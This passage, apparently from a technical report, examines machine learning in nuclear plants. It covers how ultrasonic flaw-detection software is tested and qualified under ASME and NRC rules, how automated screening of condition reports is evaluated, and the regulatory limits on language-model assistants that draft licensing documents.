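Reading a few tubes in full at each outage, much like the calibration rota for sensors, would have taken less work than reading every tube. Vattenfall could also have asked SQC to hide artificial flaws in the plant's own recordings, so that the analysts could base their trust in the model on how many it found and missed. These flaws would have to come from a different source than the virtual flaws used to train the model, or it might find them more easily than real cracks.

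EPRI suggested in 2022 that a procedure could require analysts to read some data on either side of each flag. That would help them find a crack just outside a flagged region, but not one in a tube where the model had flagged nothing.

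## American tests of ultrasonic software on known cracks

An American plant that wanted to copy Ringhals would have no qualification body to apply to. Its inspections follow the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, whose Section XI covers plants in service. *Findings of a Literature Survey on Machine Learning for Nondestructive Examination* (Ramuhalli, Sun and colleagues, 2021) explains that section 50.55a of the NRC's regulations makes the Code binding, and that qualified inspectors typically analyse the data by hand.

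### From prescribed methods to proven performance

Section XI once prescribed how to carry out an ultrasonic inspection but did not require proof that the method found cracks. Inspectors failed to detect or properly characterise flaws that later led to leaks (EPRI Journal, 2026). EPRI, the NRC and the owners of boiling water reactors responded with a joint testing and training programme. In October 1984 the NRC and the industry discussed a draft qualification document, and an ASME task group then wrote the rules that became Appendix VIII of Section XI. An account published by the NRC calls the change "revolutionary".

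Appendix VIII requires a performance demonstration, which tests whether inspectors, their procedure and their equipment can find and size flaws in test pieces, or mock-ups. An older EPRI report found that experienced, certified personnel rarely had a pass rate above 50 per cent on their first attempt, so nearly passing is a better result for software than it may sound.

A plant that wants to depart from the Code has three main routes:

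- **A new edition.** ASME revises the Code and the NRC adopts the revision, often with conditions. This is slow. The NRC proposed adopting the 2023 edition in February 2026.
- **A code case.** ASME publishes an alternative to a particular rule. The NRC lists the alternatives it accepts for inspections in Regulatory Guide 1.147, and plants may use them voluntarily.
- **A request for one plant.** The licensee asks the NRC to authorise an alternative or grant relief from a requirement, for example by showing that its own method is safe enough.

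### Where assistance ends

Appendix VIII had an article on computer algorithms, VIII-4200, before machine learning reached inspection. In January 2025, *NDE-related Action Items* (Orihuela and Swain, 2025) reported that ASME was working on a revision to cover the use and qualification of machine learning. A companion proposal would add "assisted data analysis" and "autonomous data analysis" to the Code's glossary. Neither proposal had a ballot date.

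The wording of those two definitions could matter more than the rest of the revision. EPRI's use of "assist" covers flagged-only review, because a qualified inspector still decides on every flag. Such a procedure will count as assisted analysis if ASME adopts a similar definition, but as at least partly autonomous if ASME's definition requires an analyst to read all the data.

Software that reported findings without an analyst would not fit the present arrangement under either definition. To use such software, a plant would need one of the three routes above and would still have to satisfy Appendix B of the NRC's regulations, which separately requires qualified personnel.

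### Forty flaws in dissimilar metal welds

The NRC pays Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate commercial tools, partly because the industry expects a shortage of certified analysts. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tested Box, a product from Trueflaw, which also made the Ringhals model. They tested it on dissimilar metal welds, which join pipes to vessel nozzles made of a different metal. Their coarse grain scatters sound and makes cracks harder to pick out.

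Most of the mock-ups were 12 to 14 inches in diameter, and one was 36 inches. Two had a full layer of weld metal over the original weld, as a plant might add for a repair. Most of the flaws were thermal fatigue cracks that ran around the pipe. Such cracks grow under repeated heating and cooling. A few flaws were notches cut by electrical discharge. The team scanned the welds from both sides and ran the recordings through a model it had received in April 2025. It left out scans of cast stainless steel because no applicable procedure existed.

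The software produced a list of flags for each file. A Level III inspector compared every flag with the known flaws and graded it as one of the following:

- a detection, if it correctly identified a flaw;
- a false call, if it marked something else as a flaw;
- a reject, if it repeated a flaw already counted or had a size of zero in every direction.

In one example file, the software raised six flags for two flaws. The inspector graded two as detections and the other four as rejects, so that file had no false calls.

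The model found 92.5 per cent of the flaws and missed three, which means there were 40. The 95 per cent bounds on the detection rate were 81.46 and 99.19 per cent, so the result is consistent with a miss rate anywhere from less than one in a hundred such flaws to nearly one in five. The model would have failed under the process EPRI proposed for its vessel head tool, in which a single miss ends the attempt.

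The test conditions were fairly easy for the software. PNNL collected the test data by the same procedure as the model's training data, so the test shows little about how the software would perform with unfamiliar equipment. The flags also gave limited information about location, so the team could not require a flag to fall within a set distance of the flaw. It relied instead on the judgement of the inspector, and an inspector who knows where the crack is could count a flag as a detection when something beside the crack caused it.

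### What the 44 per cent measures

Elen and colleagues also reported a "false call probability" of 44 per cent. They defined it as "the likelihood that flaws will be incorrectly identified within the inspection", without giving a denominator.

The model's precision was 0.44, so 44 per cent of the graded flags were correct and 56 per cent were false. With 37 detections, that means about 47 false calls, not counting the rejects.

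In inspection research, a false call probability is usually the chance that a sound piece of metal is flagged. Calculating it requires dividing the sound metal into pieces and counting them. Elen and colleagues considered such a count inapplicable because the software lists suspected flaws and does not classify each region. A plant therefore can't use their 44 per cent to estimate how much sound weld its analysts would have to re-examine. The figure also isn't comparable with the 2 per cent that Argonne measured for human teams at steam generator support plates.

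The reported accuracy of 0.42 appears to be the 37 detections divided by the sum of detections, false calls and misses, which leaves out sound metal that the software correctly did not flag. The usual formula counts those correct results and would have produced a higher score from the same flags.

The number of false calls may be slightly too high because the team counted every flag of 2 mm or less as a false call, even though a few of these seemed to indicate a flaw.

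### The model that found every flaw

By late June 2025 the team had tried a newer model, which found all the flaws but made more false calls. Elen, in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, reports the same pattern for a second model and says it arrived in July. Neither account gives the new number of false calls.

Finding all 40 flaws shows, with 90 per cent confidence, that the detection rate for flaws like these is at least 94 per cent. This is an improvement on the April result, but without the number of false calls, readers cannot tell whether the newer model recognises cracks better or simply flags more of everything. Lowering the April model's threshold might also have caught the three missed flaws, with a similar number of false calls.

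PNNL also ran both models on its own recordings. This is a sensible way to compare two versions, but each reuse of the recordings is less informative if the developer learns which flaws the previous version missed. Sweden guards against this by requiring examiners to keep the flaws used in blind tests secret.

### A network that scored 73 per cent by flagging nothing

The same slides describe experiments with research models, separate from the commercial product. The team, which included researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, trained neural networks on ultrasonic images from one specimen and tested them on another. Each image is a cross-section through the metal at one position of the probe, so a long crack appears in many images.

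Specimen A, the training specimen, was a stainless steel plate with four saw cuts, each about 100 mm long and 30 per cent of the way through the plate. Specimen C was a section of stainless steel pipe with three thermal fatigue cracks. Specimen D, also a pipe section, had both cracks and saw cuts. The last column of the table is calculated from the counts in the other columns.

| Model and test specimen | Flawed images flagged | Flawed images missed | Harmless images flagged | Harmless images passed | Accuracy |
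|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classification network, specimen C | 0 | 128 | 0 | 352 | 73% |
| Classification network, specimen D | 262 | 8 | 0 | 327 | 99% |
| Anomaly detection network, specimen D | 268 | 1 | 183 | 144 | 69% |

The network flagged none of the 480 images from specimen C. The 128 images it missed came from only three cracks, but one was 70 mm long and extended two-thirds of the way through the wall. Its accuracy was still 0.73 because the other 352 images showed no crack.

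Accuracy also ranks the models in the wrong order. The anomaly detection network missed only one of 269 flawed images but wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones, so its accuracy was 69 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the network that missed every flawed image. The two networks were tested on different specimens, so their results are not directly comparable, but a buyer who saw only the accuracy figures would choose the one that missed every flaw. *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, 2023) recommends reporting several measures, including the rates of misses and false calls.

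### Why a model may need local data

A network trained on specimen A therefore worked well on one pipe section and failed completely on another. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer offer a likely explanation. They found that a network trained on simple saw cuts can recognise real cracks, as long as nothing else complicates the signal, such as sound passing through a weld. The slides label specimen C's cracks as small, along the edge of the weld or inside it. In *Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images from Welding Defects*, Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli (2024) likewise found low accuracy for small flaws and flaws inside the weld. Small flaws near welds are difficult for people too.

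Researchers crop the images and adjust their brightness before training, and Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer found that inconsistency in these steps greatly affected accuracy. A plant could presumably cause a similar problem by changing a setting that its analysts would hardly notice.

One remedy is more varied training data. Elen and colleagues made altered copies of their images by shifting them sideways, changing the gain, adding noise and filtering them. They measured the effect with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen flawed image above a randomly chosen harmless one. The anomaly detection models' results ranged from about 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.98 before the copies were added, and from 0.97 to 0.999 afterwards. Altered copies can prepare a model for a noisier recording, but they are less likely to help with a kind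 of crack that none of the originals contained.

The other remedy is to train on data from the plant itself. PNNL plans to retrain the dissimilar metal weld models to find out whether each site needs this. Most plants have many recordings of uncracked welds and few or none of cracked ones, so local data would mainly teach a model which harmless echoes to ignore. That should reduce false calls, as it did in EPRI's first vessel head trial, but it would not show that the model can find a crack in that plant's welds.

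### The work of dismissing false calls

PNNL's mock-ups contained many flaws, so 44 per cent of the April model's 84 graded flags marked real ones. In a plant, real cracks are rare, but the number of false calls depends mainly on how much weld the software examines. Suppose the software examines 20 welds, makes three false calls on each and correctly flags the only crack. An analyst would then have 61 flags to examine, only one of which marks a real crack.

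At five minutes per flag, this takes about five hours. If a full reading takes an hour per weld, or 20 hours in all, the software saves about 15 hours. The saving disappears at 12 flags per weld. These times are invented, but a plant could easily measure its own before deciding whether to buy a tool.

The number of graded flags also understates the length of the list, because the analyst has to deal with the rejected flags too. Many of these are further echoes from the same crack, some from its tip and others from sound that changed from one type of wave to another on the way. But tip echoes can help the analyst estimate the crack's depth, and a second flag offers another chance to notice a crack after dismissing the first flag.

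Reviewing false calls takes time, but the larger problem is the judgement needed to reject them without also rejecting real cracks. On a test with 40 flaws, the Swedish limits for analysts would allow eight false calls and require at least 32 detections. To meet those limits, an analyst working only from the April model's list would have to reject at least 39 of its 47 false calls while keeping at least 32 of its 37 real flaws.

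The newer model catches more but leaves more to throw out. Suppose an analyst using the April model accepts 95 per cent of the correct flags. Together they detect 0.925 × 0.95, or 88 per cent of the flaws. With the newer model, which flagged every flaw, the pair would do better unless the longer list led the analyst to accept fewer than 88 per cent of the correct flags. Most analysts would probably stay above that for clear cracks. For faint ones it is less certain, since Argonne's resolution analysts dismissed correct flags in 13 of 33 difficult cases. (Whether a long run of false calls makes people dismiss more real ones belongs with the evidence on human checking, which a later section weighs.)

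A developer could shorten the list by making the model less sensitive to unusual echoes. But a US Air Force researcher, writing for ASNT in 2023, warned that statistical methods tend to ignore rare features unless the training data contain enough of them, and could therefore miss flaws.

### What the NRC accepts, and what has followed

NRC staff have presented their view of AI in inspection at two annual meetings with the industry. NRC (2025) lists a talk on the agency's position that January, and NRC (2026) lists one a year later on its perspective on implementing the technology. A talk cannot change a regulation, however, so what a plant may do still depends on section 50.55a and the Code:

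| Use of the software | What the plant needs |
|---|---|
| Backup check, with the official reading unchanged | No qualification |
| Software flags, a qualified analyst decides | A successful performance demonstration of the AI-assisted procedure |
| Software reports its findings with no analyst | A change to the Code, an accepted code case or the NRC's permission for that plant |

Inspection vendors can already take the second route, according to EPRI's *Applying Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Reduce Primary Component NDE Inspection*.

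For the third row, the research the NRC has paid for is the best guide to what it would want. Ramuhalli and colleagues designed their work to support the agency's decisions on relief requests and Code changes involving automated analysis. In 2021 they found little published evidence on how machine learning affects the probability of detection, or on how to show that a model will work on new data. They also thought that reviewers would need information about the software tools and how the developers had used them. Four years later, Elen and colleagues still listed detection probability and validation methods as future work. A plant that applied today to remove its analysts would have to supply most of this evidence itself.

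It would probably also need to say how anyone would discover a crack the software missed. At present an analyst can open a recording the software has passed, but without an analyst nobody would do so unless the plant added an audit.

The industry has been working on a qualification protocol for AI. The protocol was probably unfinished in January 2026, when a presentation on it was titled "AI Qualification Protocol Development", according to the NRC. PNNL and Oak Ridge presented updates at the same meeting. PNNL planned to test models for vessel heads, core shrouds, visual inspections inside the vessel and hand-held ultrasonic probes.

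The rules have changed less. In February 2026, the NRC proposed to adopt the 2023 edition of the Code, but that edition predates ASME's work on the machine learning article, so the rule would not bring the new definitions into force. In June 2026, NRC (2026) listed "Streamlining 50.55a" among its open action items with the industry, which could eventually shorten the wait for those definitions.

Cast stainless steel, which Elen and colleagues left out of their test, has such a coarse grain that many people once considered it impossible to inspect. According to PNNL (2026), the laboratory's research helped show that modern methods can inspect it reliably, and gave the NRC a technical basis for approving rules on how to do it. PNNL is now doing the same kind of research on automated analysis.

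## Automatic sorting of plant condition reports

Inspections find only some of a nuclear plant's problems. Workers notice many of the others and record them in condition reports, which some companies call incident reports. These may concern anything from a cracked sidewalk to a safety pump that failed to start. A typical American plant receives 10,000 or more a year, according to NEI's *CAP Intelligent Advisor*.

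A condition report usually goes first to its author's supervisor, and the operations shift may judge whether the equipment still works. A screening committee then decides how serious the problem is, which group owns it and what work should follow. At one plant described in EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), five or six people met four times a week to screen reports, with input from 20 to 30 others. The plant screened about 9,000 reports a year at a cost of roughly $112 each.

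The committee's most important decision is whether a report describes a "condition adverse to quality". Criterion XVI of Appendix B requires licensees to promptly identify and correct such conditions, which include failures, malfunctions and defective equipment. If the condition is significant, the licensee must also determine its cause, prevent it from recurring and report it to management. If a significant condition is classified as an ordinary one, the licensee may therefore repair it without investigating its cause.

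Criterion XVI requires "measures" to ensure that conditions adverse to quality are promptly identified and corrected. Unlike the criterion on nondestructive testing, it does not require a person to do the work. A plant can probably use software to screen its reports without asking the NRC for permission, but it is still responsible for any problem the software misses.

Engineers also read condition reports to comply with the maintenance rule, section 50.65 of the NRC's regulations, which requires plants to monitor whether their maintenance is effective. Plants usually do this by setting performance criteria for each system and counting functional failures, which are times when equipment could not do the job the rule covers. If a plant allows a system two failures in three years, a third would require the plant to set goals for the system and monitor it more closely. But the count stays at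 two if nobody recognises that the third report describes a functional failure.

Such failures are rare. Hodges, Hess and Burr (2021), in *Use of Data Analytics to Obtain Cost Reductions and Performance Improvements*, put them at 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of reports. A two-unit plant that writes 15,000 reports a year would have 15 to 30 of them.

### From past reports to a queue

A text classifier learns to imitate the people who sorted earlier reports. EPRI's guide and the projects it describes suggest roughly this sequence:

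1. Developers collect past reports, usually tens of thousands, with the decisions people made about them.
2. They remove everything that staff wrote after the decision. A later repair order or cause evaluation would give away the answer, so the model would do well in development and fail in use.
3. They turn the text into numbers. The simplest way is to count words and short phrases. Larger neural networks also use the context of each word.
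4. They train the model to match the human decisions.
5. The model scores each new report, and thresholds determine whether it goes to a person and to whom.

A keyword list is easier to build but sorts reports poorly. EPRI gives the example of a rule that flags any mention of high-pressure safety injection, an emergency cooling system. The rule would also flag a report that an operator arrived late for training on that system.

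Exelon, whose nuclear plants now belong to Constellation, built its maintenance rule tool with the consulting firm Jensen Hughes. Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges (2021) describe the method in *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project*. The software splits a report's text into phrases of one to three words and calculates how strongly each points to a real problem. A neural network combines these results with the answers to yes-or-no questions on the form, such as whether the equipment was operable. Their slides appear to show that reports scoring above 80 per cent go to a committee, those between 50 and 80 per cent go to a system engineer, and those below 50 per cent get "no further review".

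An invented calculation shows why a threshold of 50 per cent can be risky for rare events. Suppose 0.15 per cent of reports describe a functional failure, and the phrase "failed to start" appears in 20 per cent of those reports and 0.1 per cent of the others. The chance that a report with the phrase describes a functional failure is

0.0015 × 0.2 / (0.0015 × 0.2 + 0.9985 × 0.001) = 23 per cent.

A report containing the phrase is about 150 times as likely to involve a failure, yet it would still fall below the cutoff without other evidence of one. Developers can counter this by training on a sample with a larger share of failures, but then the score no longer equals the real chance of a failure.

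### Old labels, old mistakes

The human decisions used as training labels are sometimes wrong. EPRI's guide, drawing on anecdotal experience, estimates the error rate of manual screening at 1 to 2 per cent for the most important fields and 25 per cent or more for trend codes, the labels that group similar problems.

Random labeling mistakes do limited harm because correct examples of the same kind outnumber them, but habitual mistakes do more. If a committee has always treated oil under a certain type of pump as a housekeeping matter, the model learns to do the same. The same committee labeled the reports held back for testing, so the model's answer is scored as correct. A measured miss rate of zero therefore means only that the model flagged every test report the committee had flagged.

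Some labels in Exelon's records deserve a second look. In the 2021 update of *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project*, Alvey, Miller and Al Rashdan counted about 409,000 reports from 2017 to 2021. About 4,200 had one of the three highest severity levels. Of these, 45 were not classed as adverse to quality, including two at the highest level. These labels may be correct, since an event can have serious consequences without involving nuclear quality, but a model would learn from them whether they were right or wrong.

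The set also contained only five reports at the highest severity, too few to train a classifier to recognise that category. EPRI expects plants to keep sorting their most critical reports by hand.

### Exelon's maintenance rule tool

Hodges, Hess and Burr report that the developers had about 650,000 reports from 2015 to 2019. They trained the model on 420,000 and tested it on 80,000. During 2019 the software analysed all new reports while plant experts continued to review them. Once the company judged the software good enough to satisfy the maintenance rule, the parallel human review "was discontinued".

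This trial was much more informative than the few days of full review at Ringhals, where there may have been no cracks to miss. If the remaining 150,000 or so reports came from the field check, they would have included 150 to 300 functional failures, enough to reveal a poor detection rate. Hodges and colleagues call the tool's performance adequate in their abstract but give no miss rate for that year.

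The best-known claim about the tool comes from Hess and Hodges (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Mitigate Risk in Nuclear Power Plants*, a post on the Jensen Hughes website. It promises "zero missed high safety significance" reports and less than 15 per cent false positives on an independent set of reports. The post includes no data. Five months later, Alvey and colleagues presented these figures:

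| Model | Data | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Neural network alone | Training | 2% | 0% |
| Neural network alone | Test | 3% | 6% |
| Combined model | Training | 15% | 0% |
| Combined model | Test | 20% | 2% |

The vendor's claim is closer to the combined model's results on its training data than to its results on the test data. The claim and the test results could both be accurate, because Hess and Hodges counted only misses of high safety significance, while the slides counted all real issues. Their claim is also close to the target of fewer than 20 per cent false positives and about zero missed failures of highly safety-significant equipment, which Retzer (2021) showed the NRC the same month in *Exelon Use of Analytics*. The most likely source of supporting data is a 2021 conference paper by Hess, Hodges and two Exelon colleagues, listed by the American Nuclear Society.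 Until someone checks the claim against such data, it is best attributed to the vendor.

Even a true zero would mean little without the number of highly significant failures in the test set, which the post does not give.

The false alarm figure is also ambiguous. The slides call it the false discovery rate, which normally means the share of flagged reports that are false alarms. But they describe it as the fraction that staff will need to evaluate because of false alarms, which could mean a share of all reports. The test set of 80,000 reports would contain about 120 functional failures, of which the combined model would miss two or three. It would also raise about 30 false alarms on the first reading and about 16,000 on the second. The tool would be useful either way, but engineers would have far more reports to check on the second reading.

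Exelon then started on the larger task of general screening. It planned separate classifiers for severity, priority, repeat work, failures of critical components and several other decisions, with a goal of cutting screening effort by about 80 per cent at first and 95 per cent later. It planned a pilot for early 2022. The software was also meant to give a written reason for each decision, which would help only people who opened the record.

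### Idaho's MIRACLE and the problem of local habits

Idaho National Laboratory, a partner in Exelon's project, has its own tool, MIRACLE. The tool gives each report a confidence score for whether it describes a condition adverse to quality, according to the laboratory's *MIRACLE*. It also finds groups of words that tend to occur together and uses them to assign topics, so a plant can see, for example, whether reports about emergency sirens are becoming more common.

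The laboratory tested how well a model trained at one utility works at another. The results, which Alvey and colleagues gave without defining the measure, were as follows:

| Reports tested | Model from utility 1 | Model from utility 2 | Combined model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Utility 1 | 84% | 75% | over 85% |
| Utility 2 | 77% | 90% | over 90% |

Each model did worse on reports from a utility it was not trained on. Companies word their reports differently and probably also use different thresholds for what counts as adverse to quality. At Exelon about three-quarters of reports counted as adverse to quality, while at another utility in EPRI's survey most did not. A plant that buys a model trained elsewhere may therefore have its reports sorted by another company's standard of what is minor. Training on data from both utilities seems to have solved most of the problem in this test.

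Ahmad Al Rashdan, who leads the work at Idaho, told Reuters Events in *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* that in tests against humans "the machine outperformed the human every time", but the article gives no figures. Such a test needs an answer key more reliable than ordinary screening, such as the agreed judgement of several experts who had plenty of time. If the key were the committee's old decisions, the committee would score 100 per cent by definition.

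### Nuclearn and the plants it surveyed

Nuclearn, a company that sells AI software to nuclear plants, wrote the EPRI guide under contract. The guide is the fullest public account of the subject, but it recommends that utilities consider hiring an experienced vendor, so its authors had an interest in the conclusion. It gives no error rates for a Nuclearn product. Instead it describes unnamed utilities, one of which, Utility A, is evidently Exelon, since the footnotes lead to Exelon's slides. Three of the other utilities supplied nothing. Utility H was still planning its system, and the remaining three had got much further:

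| Utility | Reported result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| D, using IBM's Watson | 96.9% accuracy on adverse or not; 80.0% on that and severity together | Reviewed recommendations by exception |
| E, built in-house | About 79% accuracy on test data | Everything; the pilot was not good enough to automate |
| G, built in-house | No errors in severity among automated reports | Screened the 80% of reports that the tool did not automate |

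At 96.9 per cent accuracy, Utility D's system would misclassify about 280 of 9,000 reports a year as adverse or not adverse. About 1,800 would have at least one of the two fields wrong. The guide does not separate these errors into misses and false calls. Utility D nevertheless used the system to eliminate its screening meeting and two rounds of preliminary screening, and EPRI put the new cost at about $13 a report. Reviewing "by exception" presumably means that people look closely only when a recommendation seems wrong, so the check depends on their noticing errors.

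Utility G was more careful: from autumn 2019 to summer 2021, it used its tool only to make recommendations, and the committee still decided every case. It then let about 10 per cent of reports bypass the committee, and later about 20 per cent, or 4,000 of its 20,000 a year. Its staff paid particular attention to severity because, in EPRI's words, classifying an adverse condition as not adverse "would be extremely detrimental to the project".

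None of this quite amounts to software closing a report by itself. At Utility G, an automated report skips the committee and goes to management review with its severity, owner and follow-up work already filled in. Exelon's tool ended human review only of whether the event was a functional failure, and the report remained in the corrective action programme. A patent, *Automated screening, remediation, and disposition of issues in energy facilities*, describes software that would also dispose of issues, but a patent shows only that someone designed such a system. In EPRI's survey, no plant had gone further than fully automating trend codes, which Utility G had done since mid-2019.

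### The price of a wrong decision

EPRI's guide uses "false positive" for a report that the software wrongly automated. With ultrasonic tools, an error like passing a serious report as minor would be called a miss, so a reader comparing the two kinds of figures could mistake one type of error for the other.

The guide also gives a formula for how confident the software should be before it skips the human step. If *V* is the value of automating a report correctly and *C* is the cost of automating one wrongly, the break-even confidence is *C* / (*V* + *C*). If a correct decision saves $100 and a wrong one costs $2,400, the break-even confidence is 96 per cent. Of every 100 reports at that level, 96 save a total of $9,600 and the other four lose the same amount.

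The threshold depends almost entirely on *C*, the cost of a wrongly sorted report. According to EPRI, estimates usually include only the direct cost of reclassifying the report and misdirecting some work. If a wrongly sorted report led to a failure costing $240,000, the threshold would be 99.96 per cent, and few models give confidence scores that are reliable to that precision. EPRI acknowledges that scores are almost always somewhat miscalibrated and advises plants to begin with much stricter thresholds than the formula gives. A model can also give a high score to a report unlike anything in its training data, so EPRI recommends a separate check that sends unfamiliar reports to people.

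The guide sensibly compares the software with the committee rather than with perfection. If people get 1 or 2 per cent of important decisions wrong, a tool with the same error rate would leave the plant no worse off on average. However, different committees make different mistakes, while a model repeats the same mistake every time the same kind of report comes in.

### What an investigator could reconstruct

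For every automated decision, EPRI advises plants to record the threshold, the exact model, the list of possible labels, the system's configuration and the data the model used. This is considerably more than Appendix B lists. An investigator could use the record to see how close a missed report came to being sent to a human reader.

Practice was well behind this advice in 2022. The survey found that no utility monitored its system as core company software, and that specific quality control methods were not apparent anywhere. The entry for Utility A does mention monitoring and retraining, so the finding may mean that no utility met the authors' standard. The lack of apparent quality control methods makes Utility G's record of no severity errors hard to interpret, since the guide does not explain how anyone looked for them. The guide is also inconsistent about monitoring. It warns that a system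 without auditing and monitoring has a high risk of failure, but elsewhere suggests that a plant could save money by omitting monitoring and logging if it used cautious thresholds and automatic fallbacks.

Plants also need to keep sorting by hand some of the reports that are sorted automatically. EPRI suggests a long-term sample of 5 to 10 per cent, with reviewers who do not know which reports are in the sample. At Utility G that would be 200 to 400 reports a year, or about one a day. At Utility D's old cost of $112 per report, this would cost $22,000 to $45,000 a year. The sample also provides new human labels for retraining. Without them, a retrained model would either learn nothing new about minor reports or learn from its own earlier decisions.

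Seemingly trivial changes can make all this necessary. If a plant renames "Mechanical Maintenance B" as "Valve Maintenance One", a human screener adjusts within a day, but the model may start to misclassify reports from that group. Utility G added notes to its procedures telling anyone who revises them to warn the software's owner.

### The NRC's position

The NRC has known about these tools since at least March 2021, when Exelon presented its maintenance rule tool at an NRC conference. Exelon also presented its screening project at two NRC workshops later that year. According to EPRI, the first systems, which plants introduced between 2017 and 2019, received "minimal regulatory scrutiny". By 2021 the agency had become more involved and generally welcomed the technology, but early signs suggested it would focus on AI that directly affects the plant rather than on administrative processes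 such as report screening.

This distinction is less clear than it sounds, because the administrative process determines which equipment gets repaired. The maintenance rule has received more attention. The NRC's *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a 2022 contractor report, notes that some licensees were replacing the method the NRC had endorsed with one that relies more on data analysis. The agency's resident inspectors, who work at the plants, therefore had to understand the tools well enough to judge whether licensees still met the rule.

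Inspectors also check the corrective action programme, looking for significant conditions, repeated equipment failures and problems left uncorrected for a long time. The Exelon project proposed to help them with a data portal and software that would highlight risk-significant information. This would save inspectors time, but if they chose their cases from what the software highlighted, both the plant and the regulator could miss a report wrongly ranked as minor. Exelon's partners used two different methods, a classifier from Jensen Hughes and topic analysis from Idaho, and Alvey and colleagues pointed out that this allows independent validation. An inspector could get similar protection by reviewing some low-level reports chosen at random.

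### Reports that nobody reads again

Suppose a worker wipes up a little oil beneath a standby pump and reports it. Nine days later, someone else reports that the pump sounds rough during a test. Each report is minor on its own, so a classifier that scores them one at a time could reasonably put both below the threshold. A maintenance supervisor on the screening committee might remember the first report on hearing the second and ask for the bearing to be examined, but can't do so if both reports bypass the committee.

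Plant staff may not discover a sorting error, either. According to EPRI, one way to detect errors is to compare the software's original entries with those in the finished record, but this catches a mistake only if somebody later corrects it. If the software sorts a serious report as minor, and staff make a quick repair and close it, the entries will match and the report will count as correctly sorted. When the pump later fails, the new report will probably be sorted correctly as serious, and only an investigator who searches the old records would connect it with the earlier two.

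Trend codes are meant to reveal such patterns, but they are the least reliable labels. EPRI advises plants to automate them first because a single wrong code does little harm. A plant that automates both severity and trend codes could lose two chances to notice the same problem. Topic analysis like MIRACLE's could restore one of those chances if it covers every report regardless of severity and a person reviews the results.

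The steps before any software scores a report offer some protection. The report's author has judged the problem worth writing down, and at Exelon the operations shift has answered questions about whether the equipment works. EPRI also suggests simple rules that always send certain reports to people, such as those that mention safety culture or come from auditors. Another inexpensive check would be to tell the author how the software sorted the report and let them object, since they may know best that a pump noise, for example, was new.

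## Drafted licensing documents and plant assistants

Language models, which generate text in reply to a question or instruction, now help engineers search records of past equipment problems. They also draft the safety documents that companies submit for approval. An engineer who learns that a standby pump sounds rough, for example, can use a model to look for similar trouble at other plants in old condition reports, NRC notices and other companies' accounts of failures.

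IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 American reactors had received an offer that year to bring AI into their operations, and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the article at length. Of the two suppliers it names, Nuclearn has more than 65 American partners, and Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) in August. The article stresses that both companies' models report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". But the models supply information to people who make decisions about the plant, so a wrong answer could still end up in a repair plan or a licence application.

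### How NIVA finds an answer

NIVA has two parts, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. A knowledge assistant uses NRC guides, industry standards and EPRI reports to answer questions. An operating experience assistant searches accounts of past events by meaning as well as by keyword. Austin (2026) told an NRC symposium in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that promotes safety, sponsored the pilot and EPRI managed it.

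Like the drafting tools described below, NIVA relies on retrieval-augmented generation, which typically works as follows:

1. The software cuts the documents into passages, or chunks.
2. It converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. It converts the user's question in the same way and retrieves the closest chunks.
4. A language model writes an answer from those chunks and cites them.

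Nuclear Engineering International emphasises that NIVA's users can check the citations in every answer. Doing so helps them catch invented facts, but it doesn't show them what the search failed to find. If the software ranks the one relevant pump failure too low to retrieve it, every sentence in the answer can still be accurate and properly cited. The engineer would not see the missing record, much like an analyst who reads only the flagged parts of an ultrasonic recording and does not see what the software left unflagged.

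Nobody published an error rate with the launch, although the assistants went through a six-month pilot at plants including Constellation's. Austin's slides label every screenshot as unverified output. The closest available figure is from EPRI's early tests of a different prototype, which answered 80 per cent of a set of expert-written questions correctly or partly correctly. That figure is hard to use because an otherwise correct answer that leaves out an important event could presumably count as partly correct. EPRI Journal advises utilities to test retrieval separately, because a good average can hide failures caused by irrelevant or misleading sources.

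Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot planned for late 2026. It would suggest possible causes of an equipment fault, with citations, but its suggestions may not include the real cause.

### What a signature covers

Under Section 50.9 of the NRC's regulations, information that an applicant or licensee gives the agency must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Information is material if it could influence an NRC decision. The rule also covers records that the regulations require a company to keep.

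Because of the word "complete", the duty also covers anything material that a tool leaves out. An application can contain only true sentences and still break the rule by omitting a test result the NRC would have wanted to see.

The duty belongs to the company, and an honest mistake can still be a violation. A separate rule, section 50.5, applies to individuals who deliberately submit information they know to be wrong. So an engineer who signs a model's text without opening its sources has probably not lied, but the company is responsible for any material error.

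Senior officers have never checked every number in the applications they sign under oath or affirmation. They rely on a chain of engineers that starts with the person who looked up the number and wrote it down. If a model writes the text, perhaps no one has looked up the number, so the reviewer has to do the author's research as well as the usual review.

### Changes the NRC may never see

Section 50.59 lets a licensee change the plant described in its safety analysis report without a licence amendment if the Technical Specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria, one of which is that it could create a new type of accident. Engineers normally screen a proposed change first, and skip the full evaluation if the change could not adversely affect a function described in the report.

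A language model could find every passage about the affected equipment and draft the answers. It is unclear how many plants do this, and the published trials have concentrated on larger documents. In *Nuclear Industry Use of AI*, Slider and Voelsing (2025), who speak for NEI, described hundreds of AI uses across plant departments but expected generative AI in regulatory applications to be "a bit further out". They said that people validate the output and make the decisions.

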